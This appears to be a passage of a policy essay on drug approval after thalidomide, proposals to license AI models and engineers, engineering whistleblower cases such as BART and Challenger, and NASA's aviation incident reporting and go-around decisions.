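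For this reason some critics think the FDA was lucky. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank generally hostile to regulation, points out that the agency was still reviewing thalidomide when the news came and might eventually have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believed that even the stricter 1962 law would not have kept the drug out. They may be right about the animal tests. But a reviewer can make a company wait for evidence without predicting what it will show, and in this case the delay was long enough for the evidence to arrive from another continent.

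The delay did not protect everyone. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and told some of them that the drug would soon be on sale and that they need not worry much about keeping records. The FDA later found about seventeen affected children in the United States, and traced roughly ten of the cases to these supplies and the others to pills from abroad.

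### What the 1962 law changed

Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about companies that charged high prices for drugs of doubtful value. Kelsey recalled that resistance to a new law disappeared once newspapers reported the thalidomide story. The US *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law that October, ended approval by default.

| | 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
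| If the agency does nothing | The company may sell from the sixtieth day | The company may not sell |
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and it works |
| Trials on people | Qualified experts may receive the drug under a loosely supervised exemption | The company reports its animal tests to the FDA first, and doctors must normally get patients' consent |

The FDA still had a deadline. It had to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing within 180 days, but the drug no longer went on the market automatically if the agency missed that date. Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so testimonials were no longer enough.

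Companies had formally carried the burden of proof for safety, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, since 1938, although people often say that the 1962 law moved it to them. Before 1962, a drug could go on sale without adequate evidence if the FDA was too busy or too timid to object. After 1962, a company could not sell a new drug until it had supplied the evidence and the FDA had approved it. The company also had to prove for the first time that the drug worked.

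This made refusal much less personal. Kelsey had to find specific faults and put her name to them before each deadline, whereas a reviewer after 1962 could point to a trial that the law required and the company had not done. Reviewers still needed some firmness, because they had to judge whether a trial was good enough while companies pressed for an answer. The law also helped careful companies. A manufacturer that spent two years on a proper trial no longer had to fear losing American customers to a rival that skipped it, because the rival could not sell its drug there without one.

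### The cost of useful drugs that arrive late

If the FDA holds back a useful drug for three years, people die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. The victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify, and Congress wants to know which official approved it. Kelsey received a medal for refusing approval, and it is hard to think of an official who became famous for granting it quickly. A reviewer who wants a quiet career will therefore demand more evidence than patients would want. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precautionary rules in general mainly because precaution can also harm people.

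The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the new law, he built a statistical model from the figures for 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. He then calculated that the value of the useful drugs patients had lost was much larger than the money they had saved on useless ones. He estimated that the net effect on consumers was equal to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug spending.

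Other economists soon responded to the paper, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal. Peltzman's data give some reason for doubt, because the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. His model, based on only 15 yearly observations, attributes that drop to changes in the market and then predicts a recovery that never came. His comparison with Britain is harder to dismiss. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

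A larger gap is that Peltzman left drug safety out of this paper and dealt with it in a longer study. The 5 to 10% figure is therefore the law's cost before subtracting the benefit of keeping drugs like thalidomide off the market. Preventing a fairly small number of such disasters would be enough to outweigh that cost.

Critics continued to complain about delay after the argument over his figures had ended. According to the Cato Institute, by 1976 developing a drug cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade. Policy specialists were slow to engage with such numbers, and an essay on the Cato Institute's website described their response to attempts to measure the FDA's errors as "exceedingly chilly". The Covid vaccines later gave economists an example of the benefits of speed, and *Peltzman Revisited* describes the net benefits of their accelerated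 approval in 2020 as unprecedented.

In his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA's power depends on its reputation for competence and vigilance among several audiences, including doctors, companies, patients and Congress. The thalidomide case greatly strengthened that reputation. Such an agency has reason to delay approving a drug, because it can end the delay at any time, but withdrawing an approval means admitting a mistake.

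Concern for its reputation can also make the FDA act faster. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more press coverage and had wealthier patient organisations. AIDS activists who protested outside its headquarters in 1988 made delay as embarrassing for the agency as a mistake. So being too slow does sometimes damage officials' reputations, but mainly when the people waiting are organised and know what they are waiting for. Patients with an obscure disease benefit less from this pressure.

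### How much proof to ask for

A regulator can make two mistakes when judging a drug trial. It can approve a useless drug that did well by luck (a type I error), or reject an effective drug that did badly by luck (a type II error). By convention, it sets the threshold for approval so that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. A stricter threshold makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, unless the company pays for a larger trial.

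Let q be the share of candidate drugs that are useless, α the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Let A be the harm from approving a useless drug and R the harm from rejecting an effective one. The expected loss for each application is then

q × α × A + (1 − q) × β × R

and the best bar is the one that makes this sum smallest. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this kind of reasoning to drug approval and took the relative harms from American data on the burden of different diseases. An earlier version of *Is the Fda Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* gives a best threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a usually fatal disease with no existing therapy in their analysis. That is about eleven times as lenient as the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even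 2.5% turned out to be too lenient.

An invented example shows how such a gap arises. Suppose that half of all candidate drugs work, that trial results follow a bell curve, and that a trial at the 2.5% threshold misses 10% of the effective drugs. Suppose also that for a severe disease, rejecting an effective drug does 10 units of harm and approving a useless one does 1. For a mild disease these figures are reversed, because patients can manage without the drug but would still suffer its side effects.

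| Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that an effective drug fails | Expected loss, severe disease | Expected loss, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 2.5% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 18% | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The conventional threshold does more than three times as much harm to patients with the severe disease as the best threshold would, and it is slightly too lenient for the mild disease. A regulator who applied the strictest threshold to everyone would feel safe but would do the most harm to the sickest patients.

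The method requires officials to count patients they never meet. It also depends on quantities such as the share of candidate drugs that work and the harm from each mistake, which drug regulators can estimate from decades of trials. The method is less useful against a drug like thalidomide, which did its worst harm to people nobody had thought to include in a trial.

### Approving AI models before release

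Several writers have proposed that governments approve frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before companies may release them. Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the applicant must carry out, and warned that simply copying drug approval would suit AI badly. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps changing a model and other companies build on it. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms are, some of which could spread from one system to others. They did not reject the idea, and hoped that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules would remove some of the obstacles.

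*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier models, partly on grounds of national security, but it lists preparations that should come before any such law applies. It also notes that the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. These devices are a limited precedent for frontier models. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays, for example, does one task, and a regulator can check its answers against what doctors later find.

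The 1938 Act required a drug to be safe under the conditions of use on its proposed label, and Congress kept that wording in 1962. A general-purpose AI model has no such label, and the same model may write a school essay, run a company's software and answer questions about viruses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists intended use among the first things a risk assessment has to settle, then explains why this is difficult for frontier AI. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

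One response is to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major framework for regulating AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, whereas aviation engineers must show that a critical function such as flight control fails no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority first decide what failure rate is acceptable and over what range of inputs. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit for the system's real failure rate without examining its internal workings. This separates the political choice from the technical measurement. The drug approval threshold could do the same if officials stated openly which harms they were weighing.

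Small failure rates are difficult to demonstrate by testing alone. If a system passes n random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes around three million clean tests. Levy and Perl's shortcut is to alter an input slightly many times, measure how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, fit a bell curve to the results, and estimate the chance of failure from the curve's tail. On small networks built for aircraft collision avoidance, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1%. However, these networks had about 300 artificial neurons, and the bell curve assumption does not always hold for language models.

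Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system, the kind of product it suits. The method covers accidental failures but not deliberate attacks. Much of the worry about a general-purpose model is that someone will try one wording after another until it helps with a weapon. Random testing gives little information about how likely that person is to succeed. Levy and Perl cite evidence that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after trivial changes in phrasing.

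A regulator could more realistically ask for proof about particular dangers. A developer might show that a model lacks the knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon, or that skilled testers with a stated amount of time could not get past its safeguards. Neither result would prove the model safe in general, and either could stop being true when someone finds a new technique or connects the model to a new tool. Approval would therefore have to be temporary and open to suspension. The 1962 law lets the government suspend a drug's approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A similar power would work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not once the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

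Approval could also come in stages, as it does for drugs, starting with a small group of users and expanding after each set of results. Merrell's distribution of thalidomide to 1,000 doctors before approval is a reason for the law to cover use before release as well. A developer can use a powerful model internally or give selected customers access long before it applies to sell it, and a law that covered only the public launch would miss any problems during that period.

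Congress could fairly easily copy the 1962 default for AI and bar the release of a model until an agency approved it. The drug law worked because doctors and statisticians broadly agreed on what a good trial looked like, so a reviewer could reject a drug that lacked one. AI reviewers have no equivalent standard yet, so they would have to decide case by case whether a company's evidence was enough while the company pressed them for approval, much as Kelsey did in 1961.

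## Engineering licences and codes of ethics

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because she worked for a government agency that Congress had given the power to refuse new drugs. But many of the people who first notice a fault in a new technology work for the company that makes it. An engineering licence gives some of them a limited power to refuse too, and several lawyers and professional bodies want something similar for the people who build AI.

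### How a licence works

In the United States, each state has a board that licenses professional engineers. An applicant usually must have an accredited degree and about four years of supervised experience, and pass two exams, one on the fundamentals of engineering and one in a particular field. For many kinds of work, including bridges and most large buildings, officials will not accept plans without a licensed engineer's personal seal.

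An engineer who seals a plan takes responsibility for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that a licensed engineer should be in "responsible charge" of engineering work, meaning direct control and personal supervision from start to finish. Reviewing someone else's finished drawings is not enough. Engineers who use AI tools remain responsible for the work, and NSPE teaches them that blaming the software has never been a defence.

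Codes of ethics put public safety ahead of the employer's wishes. In the early 1970s, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) required engineers to treat their duty to the public welfare as paramount and to notify the proper authority of any danger they observed. A professional society can do little more than expel a member who breaks its code, but state licensing boards have similar rules and can suspend or revoke a licence. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers after two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people.

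In theory, all this makes refusal easier. An engineer whose manager wants her to seal an unsafe design can reply that the law does not allow it, without claiming to be braver or wiser than he is. He can dismiss her, but he still needs a seal, and the next engineer he asks has the same duty and could also lose their licence for breaching it.

The theory depends on engineers agreeing about what is unsafe. Suppose a manager can ask five engineers in turn and each, deciding independently, has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the manager gets his seal about two times out of three. If a clear rule raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 99%, all five will refuse about 95% of the time.

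### The exemption for industry

Most American engineers work outside the licensing system. A supporter of licensing explained in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that states license engineers who offer their services directly to the public and whose work could endanger it. An engineer who works on a manufacturer's own products usually needs no licence, under the industrial exemption. Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)* reprints figures for 1996, when 18% of American engineering graduates had a licence. The share was 44% in civil engineering and 9% in electrical engineering.

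The exemption leaves out the engineers who may need a licence most. An employee who refuses to seal a drawing may lose her whole income, whereas a consultant who loses a client by refusing probably has others. Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a manufacturer can test its products before selling them and must answer for them in court.

### Three engineers at BART

Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worked for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) while the rail system was under construction around San Francisco. Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that they came to believe BART was poorly supervising the work on its automatic train control. Hjortsvang predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Managers gave vague answers and warned Blankenzee not to become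 a troublemaker.

Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later went to the press. The board backed the managers by a large majority in February 1972. BART's management then worked out who had talked to Helix and told the three to resign or be fired. They refused to resign, and in early March BART fired them without giving written reasons. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. That October, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a control failure sent a train past the end of the Fremont station and injured several people. Several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns.

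Unger mentions no licence for any of the three BART engineers, and none of them could have kept the line closed by withholding a seal. The code of ethics helped them mainly by bringing them allies. Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and telephoned its president shortly before the board's vote. The society concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and its report prompted the state legislature to investigate BART. But BART's top managers refused to meet the society, and although it considered going to court for the engineers, it never did. Anderson (1974), who had written the society's report, doubted in *Ethical professionals without support* that engineering societies as they then stood could protect members who acted on their ethics.

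The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) went further after the three sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 it filed a brief that did not address the facts of the case. It argued that an engineer's contract includes an unwritten term that he will protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses him for doing so breaks the contract. Soon afterwards BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. They were short of money, and their case was weakened because they had falsely denied to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

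Blankenzee also complained that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. In 1978 an IEEE group gave the three engineers its first award for public service and $750 each. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics and Gaps* lists only two other major ethics cases before 2005 in which the IEEE supported an engineer, both times after the employer had fired the engineer. It objects that the IEEE later restricted such support.

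### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The coldest previous launch had been at a seal temperature of about 53°F (12°C), and much colder weather was forecast. Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing the previous July that a seal failure could kill people.

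NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. Witnesses told the presidential commission on the accident that a senior executive had asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

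The launch did not require an engineer's seal, so it made no difference whether Boisjoly had a licence. NASA wanted a signature from Thiokol, but Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to provide it, and a vice-president in Utah signed instead. If the law had required a licensed engineer to approve the launch, Thiokol would have found it harder to treat the decision as a matter for management, because a licensed engineer keeps the same duties after becoming a manager.

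The evidence was also incomplete, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. He told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Congress had placed the burden of proving safety on drug companies. A rule against launching outside the tested temperature range would have placed the same burden on Thiokol and NASA, and would probably have helped Boisjoly more than an engineer's seal.

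After Boisjoly gave the commission his memos, Thiokol kept him away from NASA, and some colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave with severe stress and did not return. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988, and he went on to lecture on engineering ethics. Thiokol also demoted McDonald, but after members of Congress protested, the company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters.

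### The Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier was a licensed engineer who ran his own firm, so no manager could dismiss him. He had designed the structure of the Citicorp tower, a 59-storey building in Manhattan that opened in 1977. It stands on four columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners. In 1978, after a student's question, LeMessurier rechecked the effect of winds striking the building diagonally. He had also learned that the builders had bolted steel joints he had meant them to weld. He calculated that a storm strong enough to bring down the tower would occur about once every 16 years if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

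Joe Morgenstern told the story in "The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis", published in *The New Yorker* in 1995. LeMessurier considered keeping quiet, and even suicide, before he told his insurers, the architect and Citicorp. Over the next few months, welders attached steel plates over the joints at night. He later said that society gives an engineer a licence and respect, and that in return the engineer should look beyond his own interests and his client's. LeMessurier had expected to be ruined, but he kept his career. His insurer paid Citicorp $2 million, and other engineers came to admire him for his honesty.

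The public did not learn about the danger for 17 years. City officials knew and helped plan an evacuation, but people who lived and worked nearby got only bland statements about repairs, and a newspaper strike kept reporters from asking more. Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, later criticised this secrecy. It left people who might have been under the tower with no choice about the risk and prevented other engineers from learning from the mistake.

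Secrecy probably also made it easier for LeMessurier to confess, since he faced only a few people, all with good reasons to cooperate. It would also have protected him if he had been wrong about the danger, and he may have been partly wrong. In 2019 researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published calculations suggesting that diagonal winds were less of a threat to a building of this design than he had believed.

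### When a code protects a job

Grace Pierce was a doctor who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 her team was developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and old people. It contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and an alternative with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Everyone except Pierce later decided to continue with the original, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. She objected that this would violate the Hippocratic oath, the traditional promise by doctors to do no harm. Her supervisor took her off the project. She came to believe that she faced demotion, so she resigned and sued.

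Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court created an exception for dismissals that violate "a clear mandate of public policy". The court accepted that a professional code can sometimes contain such a mandate, but it excluded codes that serve only the profession's interests, as well as an employee's personal morals.

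Pierce lost even though the court assumed, for the purposes of its ruling, that Ortho had ended her employment because of the dispute. She had argued that saccharin was controversial, not that it was harmful. The judges also thought the oath too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. They feared chaos if any one doctor could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project went ahead. Justice Pashman, who dissented, agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce deserved a trial. He named four detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and argued that she might be able to prove Ortho had dismissed her for refusing to violate one of them.

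The FDA's power over drug trials weakened Pierce's case. Ortho could not give the medicine to patients without the agency's permission, so the court could leave the question of safety to the FDA. That reasoning would be less persuasive for a product that no agency has to approve.

A later New Jersey case shows another limit. James Hitesman, a nurse, reported what he considered an epidemic at the nursing home where he worked. He sued under the state's whistleblower law, relying on a nurses' code of ethics that applied to him but not to his employer, and lost in 2014. According to the law firm Connell Foley, the court held that the code did not set standards for infection control at nursing homes.

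### Licensing software engineers

Most software engineers never became licensed. Texas began to license them in 1998, but in May 1999 the ACM's governing council opposed licensing "at this time", as Communications of the ACM reported. The ACM later left a joint committee on software engineering because the council thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. One complaint was that applicants would have to pass exams in subjects such as fluid mechanics, which most software engineers neither study nor use. The council also doubted that licences would make software safer. Kaner, a lawyer and software professor who had served on one of the ACM's panels, went further in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* and called licensing premature and likely to do serious harm.

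Supporters replied that licensing had helped other fields to mature. In 2013 NCEES, the national council that writes the licensing exams, introduced a software engineering exam. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. IEEE-USA partly blamed the rule that candidates first had to pass the general exam on engineering fundamentals, which many competent software engineers were not prepared for.

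A bigger reason was probably that few jobs required the licence. The supporter who explained the state rules counted 40 states that required licences for certain software engineers, but the industrial exemption exempted most people who write software for an employer. Two teachers at Rice University in Texas reported in Communications of the ACM that in four years no student had asked them about licensing, and that it was "basically invisible" in the local software industry. A voluntary licence also gives an engineer little power to stop a product, because the company can release it without her signature.

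### Proposals for AI developers

In the most developed proposal, *Setting a Higher Bar*, Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2023) argued that the law should require AI engineers to hold licences. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write codes of conduct and practice guidelines, and decide what counts as building AI. Engineers who broke the rules could lose their licences, and people harmed by an engineer's work could sue for malpractice. In court, experts would compare what the engineer did with the profession's accepted practice, so a bad result alone would not prove negligence.

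Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, sees the licence partly as a way to protect engineers from pressure by managers. An engineer could refuse to shorten safety checks because doing so would breach professional standards, and a company that forced an engineer to do it would expose itself to legal claims. Sharma gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing the disease and predicting its course. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested them. Under Sharma's proposal, such errors in a tool for hospitals would be malpractice.

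Professional bodies have made narrower requests. NSPE wants people whose AI systems directly affect public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. In advice to NIST, it proposed giving a licensed or certified person authority to approve or reject parts of an AI project. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, calls in *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) for professional registration to be a condition of all public-sector technology jobs, including those at contractors. In a poll of 2,202 adults commissioned by BCS, 82% agreed that people in high-impact AI roles should hold chartered or registered status. BCS already runs a register, so it stands to gain from such a rule.

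Dana Suskind, a surgeon, compares AI engineers to doctors and proposes an oath for them in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025). But Pierce's case suggests that an oath in general terms would not protect engineers' jobs. Others would regulate the product instead of its makers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, recently called for AI models to be approved the way drugs are, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

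Critics object that AI engineers have no agreed body of practice for a board to enforce. Sharma reports that this leads Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, to doubt that a professional standard of care suits them. She replies that licensing would push the field to develop standards, and that a board could begin by banning the worst practices. Her reply seems right for errors such as testing a medical tool on the data used to train it, but it is less convincing for frontier models, which still lack an agreed testing standard. A board that wrote detailed rules too early might also force engineers to use methods that soon became obsolete.

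Licensing would also restrict entry to the profession, because degree requirements and exams would exclude some capable people, including the self-taught. Existing members of a profession gain when fewer newcomers compete with them. In 1978 the NSPE lost a Supreme Court case over its ban on competitive bidding, which it had defended as a safety measure. Sharma acknowledges the danger of professional protectionism but thinks licensing people would favour large companies less than licensing companies or products would, because engineers could take their credentials to a new firm.

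### An engineer who objects to a release

A licence would give an AI engineer power over a release only if the law required a licensed person to approve it. Legislators would also have to drop the industrial exemption, since frontier developers employ the people who build their models, and decide whose approval counts. Hundreds of people may work on a model, and it acquires many abilities in training that nobody designed. No single engineer can supervise all of this as closely as "responsible charge" requires. A company could appoint one person to approve the safety evidence, but anyone else in the company who objected would still be unable to block the release by withholding approval.

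Under such a law, the licence would be most useful when the company had skipped a required step. If the professional rules forbade release before outside testers had finished, the engineer in charge could refuse without predicting a disaster. Any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse. If the company fired her, the engineer might also have a claim like the one the New Jersey court recognised in 1980, especially if the rule bound the company as well. A licence alone would not guarantee her job or payment of her legal costs, which is why some legislators have turned to separate laws for AI whistleblowers.

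The threat of losing a licence could also make engineers too cautious. Sharma expects them to avoid anything close to a breach and sees this as an advantage, but an engineer might hold back a useful product for the same reasons a drug reviewer might. Sharma suggests that employers could pay for malpractice insurance, which would cover damages but could not restore a lost licence.

The hardest case is a model that has passed every required test but still worries the engineer, perhaps because it behaved strangely a few times and nobody can explain why. She could not cite a broken rule, and her colleagues might reasonably interpret the evidence differently. Her employer could find another licensed engineer to approve the release, and a court that followed *Pierce* would probably treat the dispute as a difference of professional opinion.

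## Immunity for incident reports and no-blame landing decisions in aviation

An engineer's licence gives her a reason to refuse unsafe work, but she could lose it if she admits a mistake. Pilots are in the same position. To encourage them to speak up, the US government promises not to fine or suspend most pilots for an honest error if they report it promptly, which has helped to bring in more than two million reports. Some airlines also promise not to punish a pilot for abandoning a landing, but pilots still rarely do so when their airlines' rules require it.

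### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a hillside in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. Those pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

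The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that another agency should collect the reports, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System a year later. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that using NASA would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. Pilots had reason to prefer this, since the FAA could suspend their licences and NASA could not. The FAA still pays for the system.

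### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA an incident report form, online or by post. Two analysts read each one within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). The staff includes retired controllers, mechanics, and working and retired pilots. Senders give their name on a strip of the form so that an analyst can call them with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove names, airlines and identifying flight details, and code the rest for a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

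The system now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

Federal rules forbid the FAA to use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anybody, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. That alone would not reassure a pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake and may tell the FAA separately. In that case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

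- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. A finding of violation stays on the pilot's record even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot can probably rely on the waiver only once in five years.

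| What the report describes | What NASA does with the sender's name | What the FAA can do |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | Removes it | Waives the penalty if the other conditions hold |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | Removes it | Impose a penalty, using evidence from elsewhere |
| An accident | Sends it to accident investigators and the FAA | Use the report and impose a penalty |
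| A crime | Sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA | Use the report and impose a penalty |

A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude and suspects that someone noticed has a selfish reason to report it to NASA before the deadline, as insurance against a penalty. Other pilots learn from the report whatever the motive. The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

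### What the reports cannot measure

The reports show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, and the FAA warns that nobody investigates the reports or checks their accuracy, except for those that lead to alerts. The waiver probably also skews the sample towards mistakes that someone else might have noticed.

Even a trend in the number of reports can mislead. Suppose pilots make 1,000 errors of some kind in one year and report 10% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 20%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 160 although flying has become safer.

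Something similar may have happened when air traffic controllers got their own protected reporting programme. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, wrote that they then sent in far more reports, and that officials found these reports more candid and detailed. The controllers had presumably not become much more careless, so this is fairly good evidence that protection makes people more willing to report. However, the publicity and easier forms that come with a new programme could also have increased reporting.

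For a few kinds of event, researchers can estimate how many go unreported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's systems. Nobody can make the same estimate for most of what pilots report to NASA, because events such as misread instructions leave no physical evidence.

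### Why pilots rarely abandon a landing

An approach is unstable if the plane is, for example, too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it passes a height the airline has chosen, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. The rules generally require a go-around, in which the crew stops descending, climbs away and tries again. A go-around uses time and fuel, but under a no-fault policy the airline promises not to hold it against the pilots.

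*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. The 3% figure comes from earlier industry studies, which Blajev and Curtis admitted were somewhat subjective. Organisations that track the rate told them privately that it was 3 to 5%, although a couple of airlines claimed nearly 100%.

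Other data in the study allow a rough check. On almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on 0.29% of approaches. If 4% of those approaches were unstable and every go-around was a response to an unstable approach, crews obeyed the rule on only about 7% of unstable approaches. The true rate would be lower, because crews also go around for other reasons, such as a blocked runway.

To find out why, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots anonymously. In the past five years, some had landed from one unstable approach and gone around from another. The researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots would describe, so that the comparison would not simply be between cautious and bold people.

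Fear of the airline explained little of why pilots landed instead of going around. Only 3 to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around, and pilots describing a landing had expected almost as much company support for a go-around as those who had made one. The two groups differed much more in how dangerous the situation had seemed. On a six-point scale, pilots who went around rated the risk 4.2 on average, and those who landed rated it 2.4. Like the students who decided that the smoke was steam, most of the pilots who landed had not thought they were in much danger.

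Pilots who landed reported more peer pressure to land, and more discomfort about challenging others or being challenged, than pilots who went around. Among those who went around, 56% remembered someone urging the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who landed.

Some of the reasons were practical. Pilots who landed tended to consider the company's limits unrealistic, and many thought they could safely correct their speed or rate of descent until about 500 feet. They had reason to object to the limits, which are usually the same for a long dry runway as for a short wet one. Go-arounds also carry risks. A short-haul pilot may fly only one or two a year, and one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommended changing the limits so that crews would not have to abandon very low-risk approaches.

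The survey relied on these pilots' memories of events that had happened about three years earlier on average. Those who had landed often said they should not have, which may partly reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The survey also did not compare airlines with and without a no-fault policy, so it cannot show how much the policy achieved.

It does suggest why a promise alone would achieve little. In the earlier formula, a no-fault policy sets the false-alarm penalty F to zero, so going around is worthwhile when the probability of an accident exceeds c / (H + L). A pilot who thinks that probability is near zero will still land. The penalty for not going around, L, was also weak, since only about half the pilots said their company reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach.

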